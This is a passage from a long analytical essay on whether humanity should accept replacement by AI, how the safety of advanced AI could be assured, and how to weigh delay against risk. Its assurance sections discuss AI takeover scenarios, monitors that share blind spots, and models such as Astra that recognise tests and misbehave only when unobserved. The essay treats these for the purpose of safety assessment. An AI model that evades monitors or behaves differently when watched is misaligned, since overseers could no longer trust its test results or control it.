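Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. If half the people we know turned out to be made of silicon, he says, we would probably not mind much. Grau thinks this shows only that "human" in everyday life is not a biologist's term. We would go on calling our silicon neighbours human because we already lived with them as fellow humans. This is a good defence against the charge of arbitrariness, but it also implies that a machine that had shared our lives in the same way might count as one of us.

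Whether partiality toward humans is defensible depends largely on what people use it to justify. A mother may spend money on her own child that would do more good for a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's kidney. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify refusing to create successors or to hand the planet over to them, but not tormenting conscious machines for our convenience. That loyalty would become prejudice if people, to suit themselves and without looking at the evidence, denied that machines could suffer.

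One reader of Panickssery's essay objected that biology had also given him a desire to hurt his opponents, which he worked hard to suppress. He is right that being born with a preference does not justify it. But most people who reflect on these feelings endorse their love for their families and not a wish to hurt people.

### Keeping what already exists

A person can object to replacing humans without preferring humans to other beings. G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could take their place. Cohen thinks someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the statue as a mere container for beauty. Shiller's argument similarly treats humanity as one possible use of the Earth's resources.

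Cohen's bias has limits. Ralf Bader, reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2013), expresses it as a condition. If *x* exists and *y* could replace it, we should make the exchange only when

*V*(*y*) − *V*(*x*) > Δ(*x*),

where *V* is the value a thing has in itself and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets for already existing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity is worth 100 and the extra weight is 50. We should then refuse a machine civilisation worth 140 and accept one worth 160. Successionists expect the machines' world to be many times better than ours, so a modest bias would not stop them.

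Bader also argues that the bias gives us no reason to regret replacement if it is inevitable. Cohen applies the bias to things that will exist whatever we do, as well as to things that exist now, so it would favour machines that were certain to replace us as much as it favours us. Cohen's argument can therefore do little against Richard Sutton, who believes that succession is inevitable, unless Sutton is wrong about that.

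Jacob Nebel, in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), thinks Cohen's principle covers too much, since nobody has a reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. Nebel suggests that we should preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when, and because, its survival is good for it. This works well for people because, like the person-affecting view, it counts a death as a loss to someone but doesn't count a birth that never happens as one.

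Nebel's principle less clearly protects humanity as a whole. If things can go well or badly only for beings with feelings, nobody is harmed when the last humans die peacefully without children. Nebel prefers a broader view on which things can also go well or badly for ecosystems, works of art and friendships. Someone who shared this view could say that dying out is bad for humanity itself, though many philosophers would find that hard to accept.

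The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is partly to want it to last. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler lists things that would vanish with us, including singing, dancing, close friendships, family celebrations and jokes. He also thinks that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what now gives their lives value. Much of what we do makes sense to us only because we expect others to come after us.

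Machines could take over some of these projects more easily than others. They might finish a physicist's theory, perhaps better than the physicist would. Someone who teaches children the songs of a fishing village wants the village's grandchildren to sing them, and a perfect recording in a machine's memory is a poor substitute. Scheffler's argument is therefore strong against successors who share nothing with us, but weaker against Moravec's "mind children", who would grow up in our culture and might sing the songs themselves.

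The objection also depends on what people value. Nebel points out that Scheffler's principle gives people reason to preserve only the things they value themselves. A successionist who feels no attachment to humanity's future could accept everything Scheffler says about valuing and still go ahead with replacement. The objection would then have to be that replacement ruins what other people live for.

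### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why it spreads. People who build AI usually know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, yet they keep making it more capable, and almost all of them want to see themselves as good. They are also sad about becoming obsolete, dread a worthless future, want to be on the winning side of history, and have associated technology with progress all their lives. Successionism eases all of this tension at once, because if our replacement is a noble step forward, the people who bring it about are heroes.

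Kulveit says there are more common ways to relieve the same tension, such as believing that it is better for good people to build AGI first, or that the risk is small. If he is right, successionism should be most common among people who work closest to AGI, and should grow as AGI approaches. A survey could test this, but Kulveit offers none, and there are rival explanations. A Vox podcast, for example, traces the movement's appeal to old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence.

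Even if Kulveit is right about the causes of the belief in successionism, the belief could still be true. His account can reduce the weight we give to other people's opinions. Suppose half of all AI builders would come to accept successionism whether or not it were true. Learning that a builder accepts it should then make us think it neither more nor less likely, and it doesn't affect the strength of Shiller's premises.

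A reader of the essay similarly complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping worries about the spread of "doom" and had made notes for such a piece. Panickssery's preference for humans also has an obvious evolutionary explanation. If causes like these were enough to discredit a view, they would discredit almost everyone's view in this debate.

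### Sharing, changing slowly and reflecting first

Many people would accept some kind of future with conscious machines. The simplest compromise is to share the universe. One reader of Panickssery's essay proposed that people with ordinary human values keep everything within a billion light years of Earth, and that those who want to transform the universe take the rest. The same discussion suggested that we can reach only about ten billion light years. If so, the first group would get about a thousandth of the reachable volume, which is still far more than they could ever need.

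Sharing does not satisfy people who care about what happens on the other side of the border. As another reader put it, filling one part of the universe with vegans does not make up for factory farms in another. Humans who thought the machines were miserable would want to interfere, as would machines who thought human children were miserable. The arrangement would also last only as long as the stronger side kept to it.

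Panickssery would accept a very gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation comes from the one before and approves of the next. She compares this to the evolution of chimpanzees into humans. She rejects something closer to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She might even accept uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's mind, if the copies were faithful and every generation lived a full life inside the simulation. She is unsure about editing her own genes step by step until she became her own distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each step.

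Even if every step requires approval, the first generation might be horrified by the eventual result, because each change to people's minds may also change what they approve of next. The same is true of ordinary history, and most of us do not think our medieval ancestors should have had a veto over us. Requiring approval does rule out changes that nobody approved, as in gradual disempowerment, where humans slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that institutions depend on.

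Kulveit thinks humanity should reflect before deciding whether to be replaced. He thinks people could become much wiser, both individually and together, and that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to something else. He argues that we know too little about consciousness and value to make that choice now, and that it may be impossible to reverse. A successionist who is willing to wait could accept this argument too.

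A long reflection might not satisfy Panickssery, because it protects people from a hasty decision but not from a careful one that goes against them. A commenter on her essay suggested that most people, after enough reflection, might come to favour some kind of successionism and regard having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse. She agreed that even an aligned AI could threaten people whose values differed from those of whoever aligned it.

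### Refusing a superintelligence that is safe

Most of these arguments oppose only replacement, so a person could accept them and still want an obedient superintelligence. Even religious belief in human primacy does not rule one out. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* was presented in May 2026, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation. *Gone Full Medieval with Better Tech*, a hostile commentary, says the encyclical treats AI as a tool that should serve humanity. That view excludes a machine successor but might allow a superintelligence that served us.

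People who mind being surpassed have reason to refuse even a safe superintelligence. Kulveit observes that superior AI would probably undermine much that people value in themselves, including their agency, relevance and creative achievements, even if it caused no catastrophe. Chess, which people still play although machines play it better, is a poor comparison because chess players are not responsible for anything beyond the game. Someone who wants people to make the important discoveries and decisions, and not just enjoy the results, would lose that however well the machine behaved.

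Williams's example of gentler aliens supports a similar objection. These aliens kill nobody and cause no pain, so they would be safe by most technical standards. Anyone who would resist having them correct our prejudices and peculiarities has the same reason to refuse a superintelligence that would do it for our own good. The Statement on Superintelligence requires public support as well as scientific agreement, so the public could reject a system that every expert considered safe, for as long as it liked.

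Permanently refusing to build superintelligence could lead to a great many deaths. If Bostrom is right about what only a superintelligence could cure, those who refuse it would have to explain why preserving human agency justifies those deaths. They can answer that specialised medical AI might deliver many of the same cures without surpassing people at everything else. How many lives their refusal would lose depends on how many of those cures such tools can deliver, which nobody yet knows.

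## What would count as assurance that an advanced AI is safe

The last few objections to superintelligence would apply even if it were safe. Nobody yet knows how to establish that it is, and a ban with conditions can't end until someone does.

### What must not happen, and how often

An advanced AI is safe, as the term is used here, if people do not lose control of it and nobody can use it to cause a catastrophe. The two conditions need different evidence. The danger of misuse depends heavily on who has access to the system and whether its safeguards hold, so a developer can reduce it by restricting access. Loss of control depends on what the system would do, and it could happen before anyone outside the company has used it.

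It is also hard to say when control has been lost. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover would probably take many steps. A billion deaths would be an unmistakable sign, but governments might have lost the power to respond long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, would leave more time to act, but people would find it harder to agree that control had been lost.

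Proposals differ enormously in the level of risk they accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses an illustrative limit of a one in 10 million chance per year that an AI system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The table converts that limit, the American aviation rule and the 1 percent monthly cap to the same unit.

| Limit | Failure it covers | Highest chance in a year of continuous operation |
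|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues' example | An event that kills 1,000 people or more | 1 in 10 million |
| Aviation, one in a billion per flight hour | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft | About 1 in 114,000 |
| AI risk cap, 1 percent a month | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 9 |

The monthly cap allows about 13,000 times as much risk as the aviation rule, partly because it accounts for competition with China, whereas an aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft. As Buhl and colleagues explain, other industries often set one level of risk that nobody may exceed and a much lower one below which no further work is required. Between the two, a company must take every reasonable precaution. The monthly cap makes sense only as the upper level, so a company at 0.9 percent would still have to take those precautions.

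Regulators also can't simply scale up the stricter limits. A one in 10 million annual chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 0.0001 lives a year. Holding the extinction of eight billion people to the same expected loss would mean a limit of one in 80 trillion a year, and no known method could show that an AI meets it. Somebody has to decide how much more risk to accept, and engineering alone can't settle that.

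### How a safety case works

Once there is a limit, a developer can use a safety case to argue that a system stays within it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents made people doubt that following design rules was enough, since a company can follow every rule and still build something dangerous. In a safety case, the company has to argue that the system is safe, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

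Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary chatbot with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The claim is that the chatbot stays within the one-in-10-million limit. The argument is that it could not cause a disaster even if it tried, because it has none of the abilities that experts listed as dangerous. The evidence includes the results of capability tests, a report from outsiders who attacked the system, and an account of how the experts chose the list.

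The case holds only under stated conditions. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other tools, and for a limited amount of further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one. A new jailbreak, wider access or a safeguard that works less often than expected should also prompt a review. These conditions matter more when progress is fast, since a one-year margin lasts six months if improvements arrive at twice the forecast rate.

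Developers can make four main arguments that a system is safe: it is unable to do serious harm, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted to behave well, or other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, which is the easiest to test. That argument is already failing for the most capable models, as OpenAI found with Astra in August.

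Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Developers usually test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found no serious problem. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A proper case for an AI system would begin before training, when a company could still reject a design for a system whose reasoning nobody could follow. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made.

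Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting during development, so this dispute is largely about what companies do in practice. They concede there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who use them think they work. A well-structured safety case can make a weak argument easier to spot, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

### How much testing can show

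Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it performs a task, and it gets through *n* independent trials without failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than three divided by the number of clean trials, at least 95 percent of such test programmes would have turned up a failure. Testers therefore need about three million clean trials to show that the rate is below one in a million. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. Even the 1 percent monthly cap would take 300 clean months, or 25 years.

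In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for that is fairly weak, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without any. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is three failures per million miles.

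An AI company can run three million short tasks by using many copies of a model at once. But a trial is evidence about catastrophic risk only if the system had a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can safely give a system three million opportunities to seize power. The trials also may not be independent, because copies of one model share the same faults.

The same problem affects backup systems. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000 and their errors are independent, only one attack in a million gets past both. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share, about one in 10,000 gets past both, a hundred times as many. Two monitors built on similar models could easily have that much overlap in their misses.

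The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to sharing the road with them, and the old record would no longer apply. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A powerful AI would also change the world it operated in, so conditions would become less like those of the tests.

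It is even harder to show that a system is safe if it can recognise a test. Suppose a developer cannot tell which of 100 possible systems it has built. Eighty are safe, ten misbehave often enough for tests to catch them, and ten misbehave only when they are sure that nobody is testing them. If the system passes a long series of tests, the developer can rule out the ten that tests would catch. Of the 90 that remain, ten, or 11 percent, are dangerous, and passing another three million tests would not reduce that figure. Developers already face this problem with models such as Astra, which often recognises a test.

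### Mathematical guarantees

About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the figure below 0.4 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want a similar change in AI. Their proposal has three parts:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
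2. A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a firm upper limit on the chance that it does not.

In one of their examples, an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease, the specification rules out sequences useful for making pathogens or toxins, and the verifier shows that the risk from an approved sequence is below a set limit. People only have to trust the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long, and don't have to understand the AI or even the proof.

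Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in a million, a proof that covers 10,000 steps gives 99 percent confidence. For a system that takes one step a second for a year, the guaranteed probability is close to zero. This is a good reason to approve a system for short periods and then check it again, as they suggest.

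They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take over the world must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That reply is weaker, because the AI needs to predict only how its own plan would unfold, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI could do. They accept that a model of human behaviour might have to be either less accurate or less clear. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that would cover all the advice a chatbot might give.

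Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme has since dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

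His successor, Nora Ammann, dropped more of the old plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the old plan assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that this proved wrong.

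Proving that a piece of software is correct is much easier than proving that the AI that wrote it is safe. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. The AI would stay contained, and only software proven correct would be released. That software could make infrastructure much harder to attack. This approach does not show that the containment will hold, and it offers little protection against a company that runs its AI without containment.

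### Whether control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the search for assurance is bound to fail. He argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when human survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy illustrates the argument with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. One under implicit control pulls onto the hard shoulder. One under aligned control infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. One under delegated control doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good. The more the car protects the passenger from a bad order, the less control the passenger has. Yampolskiy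 concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

He also offers a paradox as proof that explicit control must fail. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying. The paradox shows very little about danger, since no human employee could carry out that order either. The trade-off in the car example is real, but people accept similar trade-offs whenever they hire a doctor or a pilot. A system that usually used its own judgment but could still be overruled might be safe enough.

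Yampolskiy's better argument is about how long safety must last. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down interviews with him and others into numbered premises, reports that he compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, someone would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. A constant risk of just 0.1 percent a year does add up to 63 percent over a thousand years. But the risk need not be constant. If it were 1 percent in the first year and halved every year after, the total for all time would be below 2 percent. Not every bug would be catastrophic, either. Permanent safety therefore requires risk to keep falling, which is hard but not obviously impossible.

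Other impossibility arguments come from the theory of computation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave as required. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. Watching the program run could reveal a violation but could never show that the program is safe.

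Pérez-Acle proves that no checkable set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A cautious gatekeeper can still keep out unsafe programs by rejecting any program that comes without a proof of safety, though it will also reject some safe ones. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare and came mostly from programs designed to defeat the checker. That is only partly reassuring, because a misaligned superintelligence might design such programs.

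Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that developers can build systems from parts they have already proved safe. They could also attach a judge that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. The judge would work for any system that is certain to finish its calculation, but someone still has to write one that can tell which outputs are acceptable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly points out that people choose which machines to build, so they don't need to be able to control every possible machine. Today's developers mostly choose huge networks that nobody understands in detail. The theorems are therefore a stronger objection to current methods than to safe AI in general.

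Yampolskiy fairly quotes people who disagree with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, though pessimistic about present methods, has said he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure. Paul Christiano thinks the failure to solve alignment so far is weak evidence that no solution exists. He adds that a proof of impossibility would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems. Such a proof would also make a conditional ban permanent.

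### The evidence from 2026

Nobody can mathematically guarantee that the largest models are safe, so a developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm has to show that the model is trustworthy or that outside controls would contain it. The evidence on trustworthiness is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of alignment training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test based on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

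Training the model on cases that closely resembled the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A good score is therefore poor evidence of safety if the developer has trained the model on similar cases, so reviewers need tests that played no part in training.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. These findings are compatible because only some training carries over to new situations. Developers cannot yet reliably predict which training will. To make a safety case for a more capable model, they would have to predict how it behaves in situations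 nobody has tested.

The argument from outside controls is also getting harder to make. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot examine the tests behind these opinions, but the employees have seen the evidence, and most of them have a financial interest in believing the opposite. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which supports Feakins and colleagues' complaint that a safety case written for release comes too late.

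### What scientific consensus would look like

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific consensus, but experts are far from agreeing on the size of the risk. Dalrymple now puts the chance of doom at "less than five percent", while the more pessimistic of the two camps that Nate Soares described puts it above 90 percent. The opinions that Yampolskiy collected in 2020 include Tobias Baumann's estimate of about 80 percent for successful alignment in a narrow sense, and another writer's snap judgment of about 1 percent for solving it within twenty years. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because these figures cover different events and periods, but the gap is too wide for differing definitions to explain all of it.

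Agreement among most experts would not be enough to show that an advanced AI is safe. Suppose nine experts in ten put the risk from a new system at 0.1 percent and the tenth puts it at 50 percent. The average estimate is then about 5 percent, even though most of them think the risk is small. Leaving out the tenth expert's estimate is hard to justify if nobody can show where that expert has gone wrong. But requiring unanimity is too strict, because someone who shares Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety could never agree.

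Expert consensus about the level of risk would be more informative if the experts first agreed on what counts as evidence. Critics could state in advance which results would change their minds, such as a method that reliably detects models hiding bad behaviour, including models that other researchers have deliberately trained to hide it. If independent teams obtained those results and most of the critics lowered their risk estimates, that would be much more informative than a poll of people who had been optimistic from the start. Finke's proposal to have experts judge whether particular problems have been solved would work similarly.

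Dalrymple's change of mind shows why the evidence has to be public. He was one of the strongest advocates of mathematical proof, but his new optimism comes largely from long conversations with recent models, which he thinks are becoming wise. He calls this evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". He may be right about the models, but other scientists cannot check his reasons. They cannot check much of the companies' evidence either, since Anthropic has withheld some of METR's most informative findings. Unless outside scientists can see the evidence and repeat the important tests, any consensus will rest partly on trust in the companies that want to build the systems.

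## How much delay a given gain in safety is worth

Gathering evidence of safety takes time, and people face other dangers while they wait. A short calculation shows how to weigh the two. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would end in catastrophe with probability *P*₀, and that safety work lowers this probability at a continuous rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *P* = *P*₀e^(−*kt*). Waiting carries a background hazard of *m* a year, the chance that something else destroys the prospect first. A launch at time *t* then leads to a good future with probability

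e^(−*mt*) (1 − *P*₀e^(−*kt*)),

where e^(−*mt*) is the chance of getting through the wait and the bracket is the chance that the launch goes well.

At any moment, further safety work improves the odds of a good launch at the rate *kP*, while the background hazard removes good outcomes at the rate *m*(1 − *P*). Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The chance of a good future is therefore highest when *kP* = *m*(1 − *P*), or

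*P* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

People should launch once the risk has fallen to that level, or immediately if it is already lower. The wait is (1/*k*) ln(*P*₀/*P*), where *P* is that level.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and *k* is 0.2, so safety work removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk each year. A person with a constant 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying would live 40 more years on average. If *m* is set to that rate, 0.025, the stopping level is 0.025/0.225, or 11 percent, and the wait is about 7.5 years. If *m* is instead 0.001, an assumed yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from other causes, the stopping level is 0.5 percent and the wait is about 23 years. The table also covers slower rates of safety progress.

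| Safety progress | *m* = 0.025 (a person's death) | *m* = 0.001 (extinction from other causes) |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.2 | Wait 7.5 years, launch at 11% risk | Wait 23 years, launch at 0.5% risk |
| *k* = 0.05 | Wait 8 years, launch at 33% risk | Wait 65 years, launch at 2% risk |
| *k* = 0.01 | Launch now at 50% risk | Wait 170 years, launch at 9% risk |

The rule assumes that the good future is worth so much more than everything before it that the value of the years spent waiting can be ignored. If the good future is instead worth *W* years of life as it is now, the stopping level becomes (*m* − 1/*W*)/(*m* + *k*). With *m* at 0.001, that level is zero or below unless *W* exceeds 1,000 years, so someone who valued the good future at less than that should never launch while any risk remains. With *m* at 0.025, the threshold is only 40 years. Applying the simple rule to humanity therefore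 requires a much stronger assumption than applying it to a person who will soon die anyway.

### Which hazard counts

With *k* at 0.2, the two values of *m* give waits that differ by more than fifteen years, even if the people using them agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast safety work is going. Much of the dispute over delay is about whose survival *m* should measure. A government afraid of being destroyed by an enemy may use a third value. If it puts the chance of being destroyed at 1 percent a year, it should, for its own sake, launch superintelligence when the risk is still almost 5 percent, nearly ten times the level that is best for humanity's survival.

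The 0.001 extinction risk is an assumption, and nearly all of it has to come from human activity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes carry an extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. If the background hazard *m* were one in 870,000, the wait would be about 57 years. When *k* is 0.2, each tenfold cut in *m* adds only 11.5 years to the wait. People whose estimates of the risk from nuclear war or engineered pandemics differ by a factor of ten should therefore still recommend waits of similar length.

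Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that on an impersonal view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. He calculated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives, even if only biological humans lived around other stars. But the resources will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about 1 percent of them.

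That comparison counts only the resources lost during the delay and leaves out the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, ten years of waiting cancel the whole one-percentage-point gain in safety. Even if natural causes were the only other risk, the gain would justify a delay of at most about 8,700 years. Bostrom's argument shows that, on an impersonal view, lost time itself hardly matters and almost all the harm of waiting comes from the background risk of extinction.

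The same paper considers the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this would make extinction a very important problem, comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, but not an all-consuming one. If medicine might let some people now alive live that long, they could lose a great deal either through extinction or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. He concluded that someone who holds this view has to balance safety against speed. His 2026 case for building soon develops the person-affecting argument and puts numbers on it.

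### Growth against risk

The stopping rule treats the good future as a single prize. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what the prize is worth if it consists of ordinary economic gains. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year that people use it. They should stop using it when another year of growth is no longer worth the risk to their lives, which happens when

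*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With *g* at 10 percent and *δ* at 1 percent, people should carry on until *v* reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, *v* rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With a more curved utility function, where satisfaction approaches an upper limit, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.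 If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so they should not use the AI at all.

Jones made up the two yearly risks as illustrations. The answer is sensitive to the risk assumed, and few people could say with confidence whether that risk is 1 percent a year or 2 percent.

Jones's second model has a single risk at launch and no option to wait. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting when growth without AI would be 2 percent a year. The parameter γ measures how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

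| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If satisfaction has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death. Longer life justifies a far larger one, because people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another. A person who wants AI to cure diseases therefore has a much stronger reason to accept danger than one who wants it to make everyone rich.

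In this model, giving more weight to the distant future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. That result assumes that people must choose now or never. If they could get the same medicine after another twenty years of safety work, they would have little reason to take such a risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and to apply these limits only then.

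Like Bostrom's 2026 model, Jones's treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than Jones's tables allow.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

In the stopping rule, the background hazard is a state risk, which builds up for as long as people wait, and the danger of the launch is a step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the effect of speed on total danger depends on which risk is larger.

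Suppose all the danger is state risk, meaning that each level of technology carries its own yearly chance of catastrophe. A civilisation that passes through the dangerous levels twice as fast spends half as long at each and so faces half the total hazard. If it stops at one of those levels for good, catastrophe is eventually certain. In their example, a world returned to the technology of 1924 might be safer at first, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Faster progress helps only if safer levels lie ahead, because otherwise catastrophe comes eventually at any speed.

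With step risk, whether slowing down makes development safer depends on how much speed raises the yearly danger. If going twice as fast doubles the yearly danger, the total danger stays the same, because the dangerous period lasts half as long. If going twice as fast quadruples the yearly danger, perhaps because developers skip tests, the total doubles. Stopping altogether avoids all the later steps, so it is always safest when step risk is the only kind of risk.

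Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as a society grows richer, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar pattern in the economics of pollution. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. Their revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

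These results are weaker evidence against an AI pause than they first appear, because they concern a change in the speed of all technology at once, whereas a pause on frontier AI would let vaccines, monitoring and safety research continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies, and they support well-targeted measures that slow general progress only a little. But a halt to AI becomes less targeted as AI does more of the research in other fields. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond to danger roughly as well as they can, and concede that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse the result.

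A pause in training would also leave existing models running. Any state risk from those models counts toward *m*, so waiting is riskier when dangerous systems are already in use.

### Whether a cap on risk and a limit on delay can both hold

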